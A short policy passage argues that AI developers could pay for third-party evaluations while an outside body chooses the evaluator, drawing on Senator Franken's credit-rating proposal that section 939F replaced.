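Most of these arguments support using developers' money and knowledge, which is possible without letting developers choose or dismiss their assessors. Senator Franken's plan for credit ratings, which section 939F replaced, would have separated paying for a rating from choosing the rater. A similar rule for AI could let the developer pay and describe the skills the work requires, while an outside body chose the evaluator. The developer could still object to an evaluator on security grounds, as long as it gave its reasons in writing and the outside body made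 the final decision.
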